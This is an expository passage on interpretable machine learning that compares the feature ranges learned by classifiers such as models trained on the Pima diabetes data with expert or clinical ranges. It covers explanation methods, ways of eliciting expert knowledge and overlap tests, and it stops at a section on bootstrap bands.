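In another experiment, Adam and Likas added two features filled with random numbers and retrained the two-unit network. It classified the flowers as well as before. For most flowers the random features made no difference to the output, but for a few, a random feature had a restricted active range. They suggest this is probably because these flowers lie close to a boundary between species, where a small change in a feature can change the output. Adding a random column is a simple control for a range check. If a real feature has a restricted range no more often than the random column does, the range is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about that feature.

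Varying one feature at a time can miss combinations, but searching all the features together soon becomes impractical. Adam and Likas scaled each feature to run from −1 to 1 and stopped halving intervals at a width of about 0.001. Reaching that width takes 11 halvings, which divide a feature into at most 2,048 pieces. Two features searched together could produce about 4 million boxes, and four features about 18 trillion. The algorithm rarely needs that many because it can discard or accept large boxes early, but the number still multiplies with each added feature. Adam and Likas call the computation intolerable at around ten inputs. The Pima data, with eight, would be near the limit.

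The method can handle much larger networks when it examines one feature at a time. Adam and Likas applied it to a network that recognized handwritten digits from 784 pixels and classified 96.9 percent of the test images correctly. The most relevant pixels were mostly on the strokes of the digit or along their edges, but some pixels well away from the digit also affected the output, and Adam and Likas did not determine why. They tested the method only on Iris and these digits, and no experts judged the ranges, so it is unknown how well the method would expose a medically implausible range.

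### Ranges with a logical guarantee

Another family of methods starts from a single case and proves that the prediction would stay the same throughout a region around it. These methods first find an abductive explanation, which is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) widen each value in the set into a range, as far as they can without breaking the guarantee.

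They illustrate this with a model that grades students. Every mark is between 0 and 10, and the final score is the larger of two numbers:

score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project)

A score of at least 9 earns an A, and a score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which gives a score of 8 and so a B. The quiz and project marks alone guarantee that grade. The project mark keeps the score from falling below 8, and with a quiz mark of 5, even perfect marks for the exam and homework would raise it only to 8.5.

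To widen the quiz mark's range, the algorithm raises the mark in steps of 0.2 and checks after each step whether any exam and homework marks could now change the grade. At 6.6 the highest possible weighted sum is 8.98, which is still a B, but at 6.8 it would be 9.04, an A. The quiz mark can also fall to 0, because the project mark alone secures a B. The project mark can then range from 7 to 8.8. The resulting rule is that any student with a quiz mark of 0 to 6.6 and a project mark of 7 to 8.8 gets a B.

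Set inversion would give wider ranges for the same student, because it holds the other marks fixed. With the exam at 10, homework at 5 and the project at 8, any quiz mark below about 8.3 gives a B. With the quiz, exam and homework fixed, any project mark below 9 also gives a B. Both these ranges and the logical rule are correct, but only the rule applies to other students.

For a real model, a solver program searches the proposed ranges for a case with a different prediction. If it proves that there is none, the guarantee holds. Trees make the search easier because they compare each feature with only a limited number of thresholds. If a forest compares glucose only with 100, 127 and 155, it treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike, so the algorithm can add or reject each interval as a whole.

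Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees trained on 38 datasets. Computing an explanation and widening it took 7.11 seconds on average, but the average for one dataset was 144 seconds. They measured speed and how much the explanations widened, but not whether anyone found the ranges sensible.

### How much a guaranteed range covers

The order in which an algorithm widens the features can change the result. Suppose a model predicts diabetes whenever glucose + 3 × BMI is at least 235, and a woman has a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35, for a total of 265. If the algorithm widens glucose first, the lower limit for glucose drops to 130, and BMI then cannot go below 35. If it widens BMI first, the lower limit for BMI drops to 25, and glucose then cannot go below 160. If the expert range for glucose starts at 140, the first order produces an excess because 130 is below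 that limit, and the second produces a gap because 160 is above it.

Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, try to reduce this imbalance. They use optimization to find the nearest value at which the prediction could change, rather than moving towards it in small steps. Their Twostep method then widens each feature's range only a fraction of the way to its limit before going back to widen them all further. With that fraction set to one half and glucose widened first, it would give the woman a glucose range from 137.5 and a BMI range from 32.5. This is a more even compromise, but the analyst still chooses the fraction, which is not a property of the model.

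They tested linear classifiers and small neural networks on 12 datasets and counted how many cases in the data each explanation covered. The averages below span the different versions of their method.

| Dataset | Features | Cases in dataset | Covered, linear classifier | Covered, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | 4 | 748 | 520 to 521 | 150 to 162 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 36 to 51 | 25 to 34 |
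| Pima diabetes | 8 | 768 | 12.1 to 15.5 | 7.4 to 8.9 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.1 |

An average of 1.0 means that explanations generally covered only the case they started from. On the Pima data, a guaranteed range for one woman applied to about 1 or 2 percent of the women. Each range took less than half a second to compute, so an analyst could produce one for every woman, but would then have hundreds of overlapping boxes to summarize. For a dataset with 30 features, these guarantees provide almost no information about a class as a whole.

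A feature can also be missing from an explanation even though the model relies on it heavily. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give an example with two features between 0 and 1:

score = −0.8 × f₁ + 2 × f₂ + 0.05

A positive score means the positive class. f₂ has a much larger weight than f₁, and high values of f₂ favour the positive class. But for a case with f₁ at 0.0526 and f₂ at 0.3, the score stays positive even if f₂ drops to 0. The explanation therefore contains only f₁, which can be widened to the range from 0 to 0.0625. An expert would learn nothing about f₂ from this explanation, and an analyst would be wrong to record its absence as a gap.

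The guarantee, as defined in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), applies only to the predicted class, so the probability of diabetes could fall from 95 to 51 percent within the guaranteed range for one woman. If a clinic acts on the probability, for example by calling in everyone above 80 percent, the analyst should define the class by that cut-off before computing the ranges.

The guarantee also has to hold for every value that the analyst allows, including impossible ones. In the model that requires glucose + 3 × BMI to be at least 235, a glucose of 195 doesn't guarantee the prediction if BMI can be 0, as it can in the raw Pima file. It does if the analyst sets the lowest BMI at 15. Experts can therefore improve the extraction before they see any ranges by saying which values are possible. Izza and colleagues cite earlier proposals for handling constraints on the inputs.

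Someone outside the organization that owns a model may be able to collect only its outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes explanations computed from a logical description of the model from those computed from a sample of its behaviour. Using a sample rules out counterexamples only among the sampled cases, but it is still more rigorous than using heuristic tools such as Anchors, which look for rules by exploring the neighbourhood of a case. The 2026 Rocha Filho paper gives an example of the kind of rule Anchors produces. It predicts *versicolor* if sepal width is at most 3.0 and petal length is above 1.5. The rule has no upper limit on petal length, so many *virginica* flowers, which tend to have longer petals, would satisfy it too.

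### Asking the model a direct question

When an expert has a specific expectation, the analyst can check it without extracting a range. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, define several queries for doing this in models with yes-or-no features. Measurements can be used too once someone divides them at thresholds, so that "glucose of at least 126" becomes a feature that a woman either has or lacks.

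| Query | Condition | Expectation it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Switching the feature never changes the class | A blood pressure stored as 0 has no effect on the forecast |
| Mandatory | Every case in the class has the feature | Everyone forecast to develop diabetes has a glucose of at least 100 |
| Forbidden | No case in the class has the feature | The model never approves a loan for an applicant under 18 |
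| Monotone | Adding the feature never removes a case from the class | A high income never turns an approval into a refusal |

"Forbidden" here describes the model's actual behaviour, unlike in "forbidden range", where it means something the model should not do. A blood pressure of 0 should not count towards any class, so the matching query for it is irrelevance.

Audemard and colleagues use a toy model that identifies hollyhocks by four features: deciduous foliage, heart-shaped leaves, large flowers and a light green stem. The model accepts five of the 16 possible combinations. All five include deciduous foliage, so that feature is mandatory. None of the four features is irrelevant. All four are monotone, because adding any of them to an accepted plant never causes the model to reject it.

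An analyst can list every combination of four features by hand, but each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, and 30 features have more than a billion. Decision trees can be checked without listing them all. To test whether a feature is mandatory, the analyst follows only the branches open to cases without it and looks for a leaf that predicts the class. Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine queries they consider, including the four above, are tractable for decision trees.

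For random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, they prove that all nine are NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every such model would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of these problems is deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no values makes a given logical formula true. Suppose a model predicts the positive class when the formula is true and one extra feature is present. The extra feature is irrelevant exactly when no combination makes the formula true, so a fast general test for irrelevance would also solve this problem. The same hardness result covers ordered rule lists, even though their individual rules are easy to read.

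These are worst-case results, and real models are often easier to query. Finding an abductive explanation is one of the nine queries, yet Izza and colleagues computed explanations for forests of 100 trees in about three seconds or less on average, not counting the time to widen them. This is a reason to try a solver before giving up, though the other queries may take longer.

A single counterexample can also refute most expectations. If two loan applications differ only in income and the model approves the one with the lower income but refuses the other, approval is not monotonically increasing in income. An analyst can look for such pairs by taking real cases, changing one feature and running the model again. A search that finds no such pair does not rule out counterexamples among the cases it did not try.

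Converting measurements to yes-or-no features can produce contradictory combinations. If the features are "glucose of at least 126" and "glucose of at least 155", switching off only the first can describe a woman whose glucose is both below 126 and at least 155. A model may give an odd result for such a combination, and the analyst would record a violation that no patient could cause. Any query about a range should therefore exclude these combinations.

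### Surrogate rules

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate an opaque one. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents a tool that builds surrogates for specialists, such as doctors, who know little about machine learning. The tool estimates how the features are distributed in the training data, draws artificial cases from that distribution, and labels them with the opaque model. It then trains a rule list on those labels instead of the real outcomes. It displays the list as a grid with a row for each rule and a column for each feature, so a clinician can look down the glucose column and see every glucose range in the list.

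Ming and colleagues measure how well the rule list R imitates the model F by its fidelity:

fidelity = (number of cases where R and F predict the same class) / (number of cases)

A short rule list may approximate the model poorly, while an accurate one can have a few hundred rules. Fidelity measures how often the rules and the model make the same prediction, but two models can agree on nearly every prediction while using different features.

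Suppose an opaque model predicts diabetes for every woman with a BMI of at least 35 and ignores skinfold thickness. Somebody has already grouped BMI into under 30, 30 to 39.9, and 40 and over, so a surrogate cannot split it at 35. Of 1,000 sampled women, 250 have a BMI from 30 to 34.9, another 200 from 35 to 39.9, and another 200 of 40 or more. Thick skinfolds usually go with a high BMI. Only 30 of the 400 women with a BMI of at least 35 have a skinfold under 35 mm, and only 30 of the other 600 have one of 35 mm or more. The surrogate can choose between these rules:

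| Surrogate's rule for diabetes | Disagreements with the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BMI of at least 30 | 250 | 75% |
| BMI of at least 40 | 200 | 80% |
| Skinfold of at least 35 mm | 60 | 94% |

An algorithm that picks the single rule with the highest fidelity will choose skinfold. The clinician then sees a skinfold range for diabetes that the model does not use, instead of the BMI range that it does. If the skinfold range looks implausible, the clinician will be objecting to the surrogate rather than the model, much as ProPublica's conclusion about race came from an approximation to COMPAS. If the range looks reasonable, nobody will investigate. Changing a few women's skinfold values and rerunning the opaque model would expose the error, because none of its predictions would change.

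A surrogate can also leave out a range that the model does use. To keep the list readable, RuleMatrix lets users filter out rules with low support, those that apply to few cases. Impossible values are often rare, so a rule about the 11 Pima women with a BMI stored as 0 would be among the first to disappear, and fidelity would hardly change. An analyst who suspects that the zeros matter can generate several hundred artificial records with a BMI of 0, have the opaque model label them, and compare the labels with those for the same records with a BMI of 25 or 30.

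## Writing expert knowledge as ranges

An analyst can check a learned range only against an equally definite statement. A doctor who says that heavier women with high blood sugar tend to develop diabetes is right, but her statement is consistent with almost any curve or rule. The analyst has to find out which values and which patients she means, and how strong her claim is.

### Kinds of statement

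Five kinds of statement cover most of what experts know about a feature, and a sixth entry records that they have no opinion.

| Entry | Example for diabetes | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | No living woman has a BMI of 0 | A BMI of 0 counts towards a class |
| Irrelevant feature | Skinfold thickness adds nothing to BMI | The score changes with skinfold among women with the same BMI |
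| Direction | Risk never falls as glucose rises | The glucose curve falls somewhere |
| Threshold | Risk climbs near a glucose of 140 mg/dL | The curve is flat around 140 |
| Class range | A glucose of 140 or more points to diabetes | Some values from 140 upwards count against diabetes |
| No opinion | The expert has no view on insulin | Nothing |

An analyst should not turn a weak statement into a stronger one. An expert who says that risk rises with glucose has not said where a diabetes range begins. Her statement is consistent with a curve that crosses zero at 100 mg/dL and with one that crosses at 180, so the analyst cannot use it to identify an excess or a gap. A threshold does not define a class range either. Suppose an expert says that risk rises at 140 mg/dL, and the classifier has learned a glucose contribution of −1.0 below 140 and −0.2 from 140 upwards. The contribution rises where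 the expert said it should, but every glucose value still counts against diabetes.

People sometimes declare a value impossible when it is only unusual. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* requires diastolic blood pressure in the Pima data to be under 120 mm Hg, but *Automatic Detection of Diabetes Diagnosis using Feature Weighted Support Vector Machines* (2012) lists a maximum of 122. A pressure of 122 is dangerously high, but a living patient can have it. Sirocchi and colleagues mistakenly name age among the features with impossible zeros, although the 2012 paper lists a minimum age of 21. They also leave out BMI, which does have impossible zeros.

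An expert who calls a feature irrelevant needs to specify which other features the model already has. Sirocchi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, in which skinfold thickness is related to diabetes only through obesity. In the data, skinfold thickness correlates with diabetes, as every other feature does. It is therefore relevant on its own, but it may be irrelevant among women with the same BMI. A random forest was 76.2 percent accurate with skinfold thickness and 77.0 percent without it, which is not a significant difference.

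Most of these statements allow exceptions. In *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) separate hard constraints from soft ones when they generate artificial cases to explain a prediction. Their software discards any case that breaks a hard constraint and uses soft constraints only to set weights and priorities. A rule that excludes impossible values is a hard constraint. A class range is usually a soft one, because some women with a glucose of 100 will develop diabetes and some with 180 will not.

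### Recording "no opinion"

For skinfold thickness, *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* sets "no restrictions due to lack of knowledge". This entry is useful because the analyst can see from it that no learned range for skinfold can conflict with that source. A blank would be ambiguous, since the expert might have had no view, run out of time or never been asked.

Sirocchi and colleagues apply two public-health rules to the Pima data. One predicts diabetes when BMI is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126, and the other predicts no diabetes when BMI is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100. Together they cover 35 percent of the cases, so about 500 of the 768 women match neither rule. A woman with a BMI of 27 and a glucose of 180 would be one example. If an analyst treated the first rule as a complete list of the values that may count towards diabetes, they would flag a model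 that predicted diabetes for her. But neither rule contradicts that prediction, and a two-hour glucose of 180 is well into the range for impaired glucose tolerance.

When a model's range extends beyond an expert's, the analyst has to ask the expert whether her range is complete. An expert who links glucose values from 140 upwards to diabetes may believe that 130 falls outside the range, or may have no opinion about 130. If she cannot say, a model that links 130 to diabetes goes beyond her knowledge but does not contradict it.

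Software can also assign a number to cases that no expert rule covers. Sirocchi and colleagues built one model that gave cases under the diabetes rule a probability of 1, cases under the healthy rule 0 and all others 0.5. This worked because they added the number to a neural network's output, and adding 0.5 let that output determine the classification. As a risk estimate, however, 0.5 would be definite and poor, since only 34.9 percent of the women had diabetes. Another of their models gave no rule-based prediction for the uncovered cases, which is better for a range check.

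### Where the statements come from

Physical limits support statements about impossible values. They apply to everyone and rarely cause argument, but they reveal almost nothing about risk.

Guidelines give definite thresholds, but someone still has to choose a guideline and translate it into rules. Sirocchi and colleagues found several conflicting guidelines for diabetes, most of them written in ordinary prose. They chose a protocol that earlier researchers had already turned into logical rules, although it was neither the latest nor the most comprehensive, and they think this choice probably affected their results considerably. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) takes its clinical standard from the same two rules.

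The translation may have introduced an error. The rules apply limits of 100 and 126 mg/dL to glucose two hours after a sugary drink, whereas *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* uses 140 and 200 for that test. Doctors use 100 and 126 as limits for glucose after an overnight fast, so their fasting limits were probably attached to the wrong measurement, and a model that disagrees with the rules might be right.

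The rules also turned "at severe risk" into "diabetes". They predict the right outcome for only 26 percent of all the women, or about three-quarters of those they cover. No woman under the healthy rule developed diabetes, so the errors come from the diabetes rule, which covered many women who did not develop it either. The original guidance could still be correct, because a group can be at high risk without all its members falling ill. For a range check, it is safer to say that these values raise the risk.

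Published studies often supply a direction or a formula instead of a range. Sirocchi and colleagues use one version of the Stumvoll index, which estimates how well a person's body responds to insulin:

index = 0.222 − 0.00333 × BMI − 0.0000779 × two-hour insulin − 0.000422 × age

The formula implies that sensitivity to insulin falls as BMI, insulin or age rises. Ten extra BMI points lower the index by 0.033, and ten extra years lower it by 0.004. The formula gives no value at which diabetes begins, so an analyst can use it to find the direction of each feature's effect but not to set class ranges.

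An expert's own judgement can fill these gaps, especially for local conditions and combinations of features that no guideline covers. But it is the hardest source for others to verify, and experts can be overconfident or disagree.

### Reference intervals and decision limits

Laboratories print a reference interval beside most blood results. These intervals are a convenient source of expert ranges, but each one excludes 5 percent of healthy people because, according to *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, it runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of their results. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, adds that the more tests a doctor orders, the more likely one is to be abnormal. If 20 tests were independent, 64 percent of healthy people (1 − 0.95²⁰) would have at least one result outside its interval.

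A decision limit is a value at which clinicians diagnose a disease or take some action. Setting one requires data from patients. A reference interval cannot show where risk rises because it comes only from healthy people. A normal result also does not rule out disease because, as *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* points out, a patient may have a disease that does not affect the measurement.

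Suppose the reference interval for triglycerides, a type of blood fat, is 40 to 210 mg/dL, which covers the middle 95 percent of a healthy group, while a guideline advises action from 150. A heart-disease model has learned a range from 150 upwards. If the analyst starts the expert range at 210, the top of the reference interval, the values from 150 to 210 count as an excess. There is no excess if the expert range starts at the guideline's limit of 150.

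Xia, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China*, found differences of this kind. They tested 3,148 apparently healthy people in six cities. The upper reference limits for triglycerides, total cholesterol, LDL cholesterol and uric acid were all higher than the decision limits in clinical guidelines, partly because some apparently healthy people had undiagnosed metabolic disease. Excluding people with several abnormal results lowered the reference limits, but they still did not match the guidelines. Xia and colleagues do not expect reference limits and decision limits to match, because experts set decision limits by consensus to catch particular diseases early.

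Their results also show how much a reference limit can depend on who counts as healthy. For women, the upper limit for the liver enzyme GGT was 43 units per litre before this exclusion and 31 after it. A learned range starting at 35 would therefore begin within the first reference interval but above the second. They had also turned away anyone with a BMI of 28 or more, so a BMI interval calculated from their participants would mostly reflect the entry rules.

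Small reference groups add further uncertainty. *What's in a number* gives 120 healthy people as the minimum for setting an interval, and only three people in a group of that size lie beyond each limit. Many laboratories do not test even that many people themselves. *Calculation of reference intervals using an indirect approach from laboratory database* notes that they can adopt intervals from the literature or from the makers of their test chemicals. Xia and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which only 12.2 percent of Chinese laboratories used intervals they had established or verified.

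Reference intervals can also miss risky combinations of results. *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* used clustering to find groups of similar blood results, one of which involved triglycerides and HDL cholesterol. Flagging results outside their reference intervals missed 70 percent of that group, while a single guideline rule caught more of it. It is better to record a reference interval, with its source and population, as a description of what is typical among healthy people than as a class range.

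### Ranges that clinicians can adjust

Some systems first calculate ranges from patient data, then let experts correct them. Wagner, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2017) built one, *KAVAGait*, for clinicians who study how patients walk. Plates in the floor measure the force of each step, and the software calculates 16 numbers from these forces, such as step length and walking speed. It stores the minimum and maximum of each number for normal walking and for each category of problem. The version the researchers showed to a leading specialist had 489 people in the normal category and 50 patients in each of four others, for ankle, heel, hip and knee problems.

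When a clinician loads a new patient, a filled black rectangle marks each number inside a category's range, an empty frame marks each number outside it, and a grey rectangle means the category has no data. A range check needs the same three results (inside, outside and no data) so that missing knowledge is not mistaken for disagreement.

Clinicians can move either end of a range, for example when a few unusual patients have stretched it. They can also enter ranges for a category that has no patients yet. The software marks categories that someone has changed by hand and can recalculate the ranges from the stored patients. The marks are useful to an analyst who wants to check a classifier against the ranges, because a range calculated from the classifier's training patients is not independent evidence, while one that a clinician set from experience may be.

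The specialist also said that a patient's values should be near the normal median but do not have to match it exactly, and that similarity between the left and right feet matters more. Separate ranges cannot express the need for similarity, because both feet could be inside the normal range and still differ too much. An analyst can handle this by adding the difference between the feet as a new feature with its own range.

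### Asking for a whole rule

An expert may believe that a high BMI matters only in combination with something else. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, propose asking the expert for the entire rule as a monotone Boolean function. A large language model (LLM) helps suggest and organize the features, but the expert makes the judgements.

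A Boolean function takes yes-or-no inputs, written as 1 or 0, and gives a yes-or-no answer. It is monotone if changing an input from no to yes can never change the answer from yes to no. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) states the condition as

f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever x ≥ y

where x ≥ y means that x has a 1 wherever y has one. Suppose a doctor judges whether a woman is at high risk of diabetes from three features: a glucose of at least 140, a BMI of at least 30, and a parent or sibling with diabetes. The doctor's unstated rule is "high glucose, or a high BMI together with a family history". There are eight possible combinations, but four questions are enough to recover the rule:

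| High glucose | High BMI | Family history | High risk? | Other combinations settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | yes | the other three with high glucose |
| no | yes | yes | yes | none |
| no | yes | no | no | the one with none of the features |
| no | no | yes | no | none |

*Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (2011) gives a rule of this form from a mammography expert and says that eight direct questions would reveal it. Kovalerchuk and Fegley report that four were enough when the questioner used monotonicity.

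That rule was part of a larger 1996 study, which used a radiologist's judgements about 11 yes-or-no features to build one rule for recommending a biopsy and another for suspecting cancer. Asking about every combination for both rules would have taken 4,096 questions. Grouping related features under summary questions reduced this to 36, and the dialogue took less than an hour. Kovalerchuk and Fegley present no new clinical data, so this doesn't show how long their version with a language model would take. In a test on 30 cases, the rules matched the radiologist's own diagnoses in 18. The other 12 depended on features outside the original 11.

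Skipping questions also makes each answer matter more. In an invented example with seven features, Kovalerchuk and Fegley settle 83 of 128 combinations with four answers, and a single "no" settles 56 of them. If the expert gave that answer by mistake, up to 56 combinations could be wrong. An analyst can guard against this by asking about a few combinations that earlier answers have already settled.

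The method also works for features with several ordered levels. For example, Kovalerchuk and Fegley take four triglyceride categories from the website of the health company Ada: healthy (below 150 mg/dL), mildly high (150 to 199), high (200 to 499) and very high (above 500). These categories omit a value of exactly 500. A clinician's rule might then be to assess heart risk when triglycerides are high or very high and at least two other blood-fat measures are raised.

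Monotonicity does not suit every feature. Both a very slow and a very fast heart rate can be dangerous, so risk does not rise steadily with heart rate. The analyst can split such a feature into two questions, one asking whether the rate is too low and the other whether it is too high. Experts who must answer yes or no also cannot answer "no opinion". Kovalerchuk and Fegley allow a scale of unacceptable, unsure and acceptable, but "unsure" is a middle grade, so an expert who knows nothing about a combination still cannot say so.

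### One session with an expert

The order of the questions below is a practical suggestion, which no study has tested as a whole.

1. **State the population and outcome.** For the Pima data, the outcome is diabetes within the next five years, not diabetes at the time of the examination. *Adaptive Thresholds for Monitoring and Screening in Imbalanced Samples* (2025) adds that the women in the other class had a test at least five years later that did not show the disease.
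2. **Agree on the measurement and its units.** "Glucose" should say whether the patient had fasted. A two-hour level of 140 mg/dL is 7.8 in millimoles per litre, the unit that many countries use.
3. **Ask which values are impossible.** Include the codes that stand for missing measurements, and keep values that are only rare off the list.
4. **Move from weak statements to strong ones.** Ask whether the feature matters given the others, then whether risk rises or falls with it, where the risk changes, and which values belong to a class. Stop when the expert has no further opinion, and record that.
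5. **Fix the comparison for a class range.** The zero line of an additive model depends on a population, so ask which values put a woman above the average risk in that same population.
6. **Ask what would change the answer.** Xia and colleagues found that blood fats rose mainly before the age of 40 in men and after it in women, so one range for all adults may suit neither sex.
7. **Write down the edges, the source and the expert's confidence.** *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* ends its overweight category at 29.9 and defines obesity as a BMI above 30, which leaves out 30 itself.
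8. **Read the statements back as cases.** If the expert has put the threshold at 140, describe two women with glucose levels of 135 and 145 who are otherwise alike, and ask whether their risks differ.
9. **Date the record and close it before showing the model.**

An expert who has seen that the model's range starts at 126 may decide that 126 sounds reasonable. The analyst would then be comparing the model with an answer influenced by the model. Wagner and colleagues similarly warn that stored knowledge and interactive controls might increase confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but they did not measure the effect. KAVAGait shows the original force curves next to its suggested category, and four of the six clinicians in a user study said they confirmed the suggestion after looking at the curves.

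The expert may still want to revise an answer after seeing the model, sometimes for a good reason, such as having misunderstood the outcome. The analyst should then keep the original answer and add the new one, with its date and the reason for the change.

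## Comparing the two sets of ranges and raising flags

Once the analyst has closed the expert's record, comparing it with the learned ranges is mostly arithmetic, but deciding which differences are worth investigating is harder.

### Overlap, excess and gap

When the model and the expert each have a range for the same class, the analyst can measure their agreement against the combined range, which holds every value that lies in at least one of the two:

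overlap = length in both ranges / combined length

excess share = length in the learned range only / combined length

gap share = length in the expert range only / combined length

The shares add up to 1. The overlap is 1 for identical ranges and 0 for ranges with nothing in common. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index.

In an invented example using the Pima glucose feature, an additive model has learned a range of 128 to 199 mg/dL for the diabetes class, and an expert has given 140 to 199. Both ranges stop at 199 because no woman in the file has a higher value. Together the ranges span 71 mg/dL and share 59. The other 12, below 140, are only in the model's range. The overlap is therefore 59/71, or 0.83, the excess share is 12/71, or 0.17, and there is no gap.

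Overlap alone does not show which way the ranges disagree. If the model had started at 150 instead of 128, the overlap would be 49/59, which is also 0.83, but the remaining 0.17 would be a gap instead of an excess. Starting at 128, the model raises the scores of some women whose glucose the expert does not link to diabetes. Starting at 150, it would lower the scores of some women whose glucose she does link to diabetes, and a clinic that uses the forecast to choose whom to follow up may miss them. The excess and gap shares should therefore be reported with the overlap.

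The lengths of the ranges also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. An expert who links "140 or more" to diabetes gives no upper end, so the analyst has to pick one. Ending both ranges at 300 instead of 199 would raise the overlap from 0.83 to 0.93. Keeping 199 but measuring the ranges on a logarithmic scale, as analysts often do for skewed features such as insulin, would lower the overlap to 0.80.

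The calculation should exclude values on which the expert has no opinion. If she has no opinion on 128 to 139, the overlap is 1 and there is nothing to flag.

### Weighting by patients

An analyst can avoid the problem of scale by counting patients instead of milligrams. The formulas stay the same, except that the number of cases in each part replaces its length. In the table below, two invented clinics use the glucose model with the learned range its developers set.

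| Measured by | Learned range only (128 to 139) | Both ranges (140 to 199) | Overlap | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 mg/dL | 59 mg/dL | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Women in clinic A | 60 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Women in clinic B | 150 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the analyst flags any overlap below 0.75, the glucose range passes when overlap is measured by length or by counting women in clinic A. It fails when counting women in clinic B, where most of those in the combined range have a glucose between 128 and 139. All three rows use the same model and the same expert. The calculation doesn't determine the cut-off, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the results. The counts should come from the patients on whom a clinic will use the model, who may differ from those in the training file.

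Counting patients also has a weakness, because it gives no weight to parts of a range that contain no patients. In the pneumonia model with the missing heart rates, the weighted excess share for normal pulses would be 0, but the model would still raise the predicted risk of the next patient with a recorded pulse of 70. Measuring by length would reveal this excess, so both versions are worth calculating.

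### A body mass index of zero

Neither version of overlap is useful for detecting impossible values. Suppose the expert BMI range for diabetes is 30 to 60, and the model's range is the same but also includes the stored value 0. The overlap by length is still 1, because a single value has no length. Weighting by the number of women lowers the overlap only slightly. With 440 women between 30 and 60 and the 11 Pima women whose BMI is stored as 0, the weighted overlap is 440/451, or 0.98.

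The analyst should flag this range anyway, because the expert has listed a BMI of 0 as impossible. A check for forbidden values needs only the list of those values and the model's contribution at each one, whatever its sign, so it doesn't require a cut-off for overlap.

Open-ended rules need more thought, because almost any rule with only an upper limit allows 0. If no record contains a 0 and the clinic's software rejects zeros, the analyst can note the open end without raising a flag. Otherwise, the rule should be flagged.

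### Separate tests for separate mistakes

Overlap can be computed only for class ranges, and an expert may have given a direction or a threshold instead. Even when she has given a range, a low overlap does not identify the mistake, so testing for particular mistakes is more informative. The invented glucose curve below has the learned range of 128 to 199 from the earlier example.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Contribution to the log-odds |
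|---|---|
| under 100 | −0.9 |
| 100 to 127 | −0.5 |
| 128 to 139 | +0.3 |
| 140 to 159 | +0.7 |
| 160 to 179 | +0.5 |
| 180 to 199 | +1.0 |

**Wrong direction.** If the expert believes that risk never falls as glucose rises, the analyst looks for the largest drop:

largest drop = the highest value of f(a) − f(b) for any a below b

Here the curve drops by 0.2 between the 140–159 bin and the 160–179 bin, which lowers the odds of diabetes by 18 percent. Comparing only the two ends of the curve would have missed this drop. The zero line does not affect the result. Stepped curves often wobble a little, so the analyst should set a tolerance in advance, such as 0.1. For an opaque model, the analyst can raise the glucose value of real cases step by step and count how many scores fall by more than the tolerance.

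**Misplaced threshold.** When the expert has said where risk climbs, the analyst can compare that value with where the curve rises most between neighbouring bins. The largest rise, 0.8, is at 128, which is 12 mg/dL below the expert's 140. The model also had a bin edge at 140, so it could have put the largest rise there. If its only nearby edges had been at 120 and 150, the difference might have come from the binning. If the expert answers "somewhere between 130 and 145", the analyst needs a conflict test that accounts for her uncertainty. A jump at a round number such as 100 needs a separate test, since doctors may start treatment there.

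The analyst should test for use of a forbidden range before running the other tests, and then remove the forbidden values from the curve. Otherwise one bad code could raise two flags. For example, if a BMI curve is at +0.4 for a stored value of 0 and at −0.8 for a BMI of 20, the drop of 1.2 would also fail the direction test.

**Failure to use an expected range.** The model may give values in the range a negative contribution or ignore the feature entirely. To detect an ignored feature, the analyst subtracts the lowest point of the whole curve from the highest and flags a difference below a small threshold, such as 0.05. A flat curve may not be an error if the model captures the effect through a correlated feature. For example, if BMI looks useless in a model that also includes skinfold thickness, the analyst can retrain the model without skinfold thickness and check whether the expected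 BMI range appears.

The glucose curve fails the direction and threshold tests and passes the others. The two failures need different investigations, because the dip from 160 to 179 may come from a few unusual patients, while the early rise at 128 may mean that the expert had another outcome in mind.

### Bootstrap bands for the endpoints

A learned range comes from one sample of patients, and a different sample would probably have produced different endpoints. The bootstrap estimates how much they would vary by drawing new samples from the old one:

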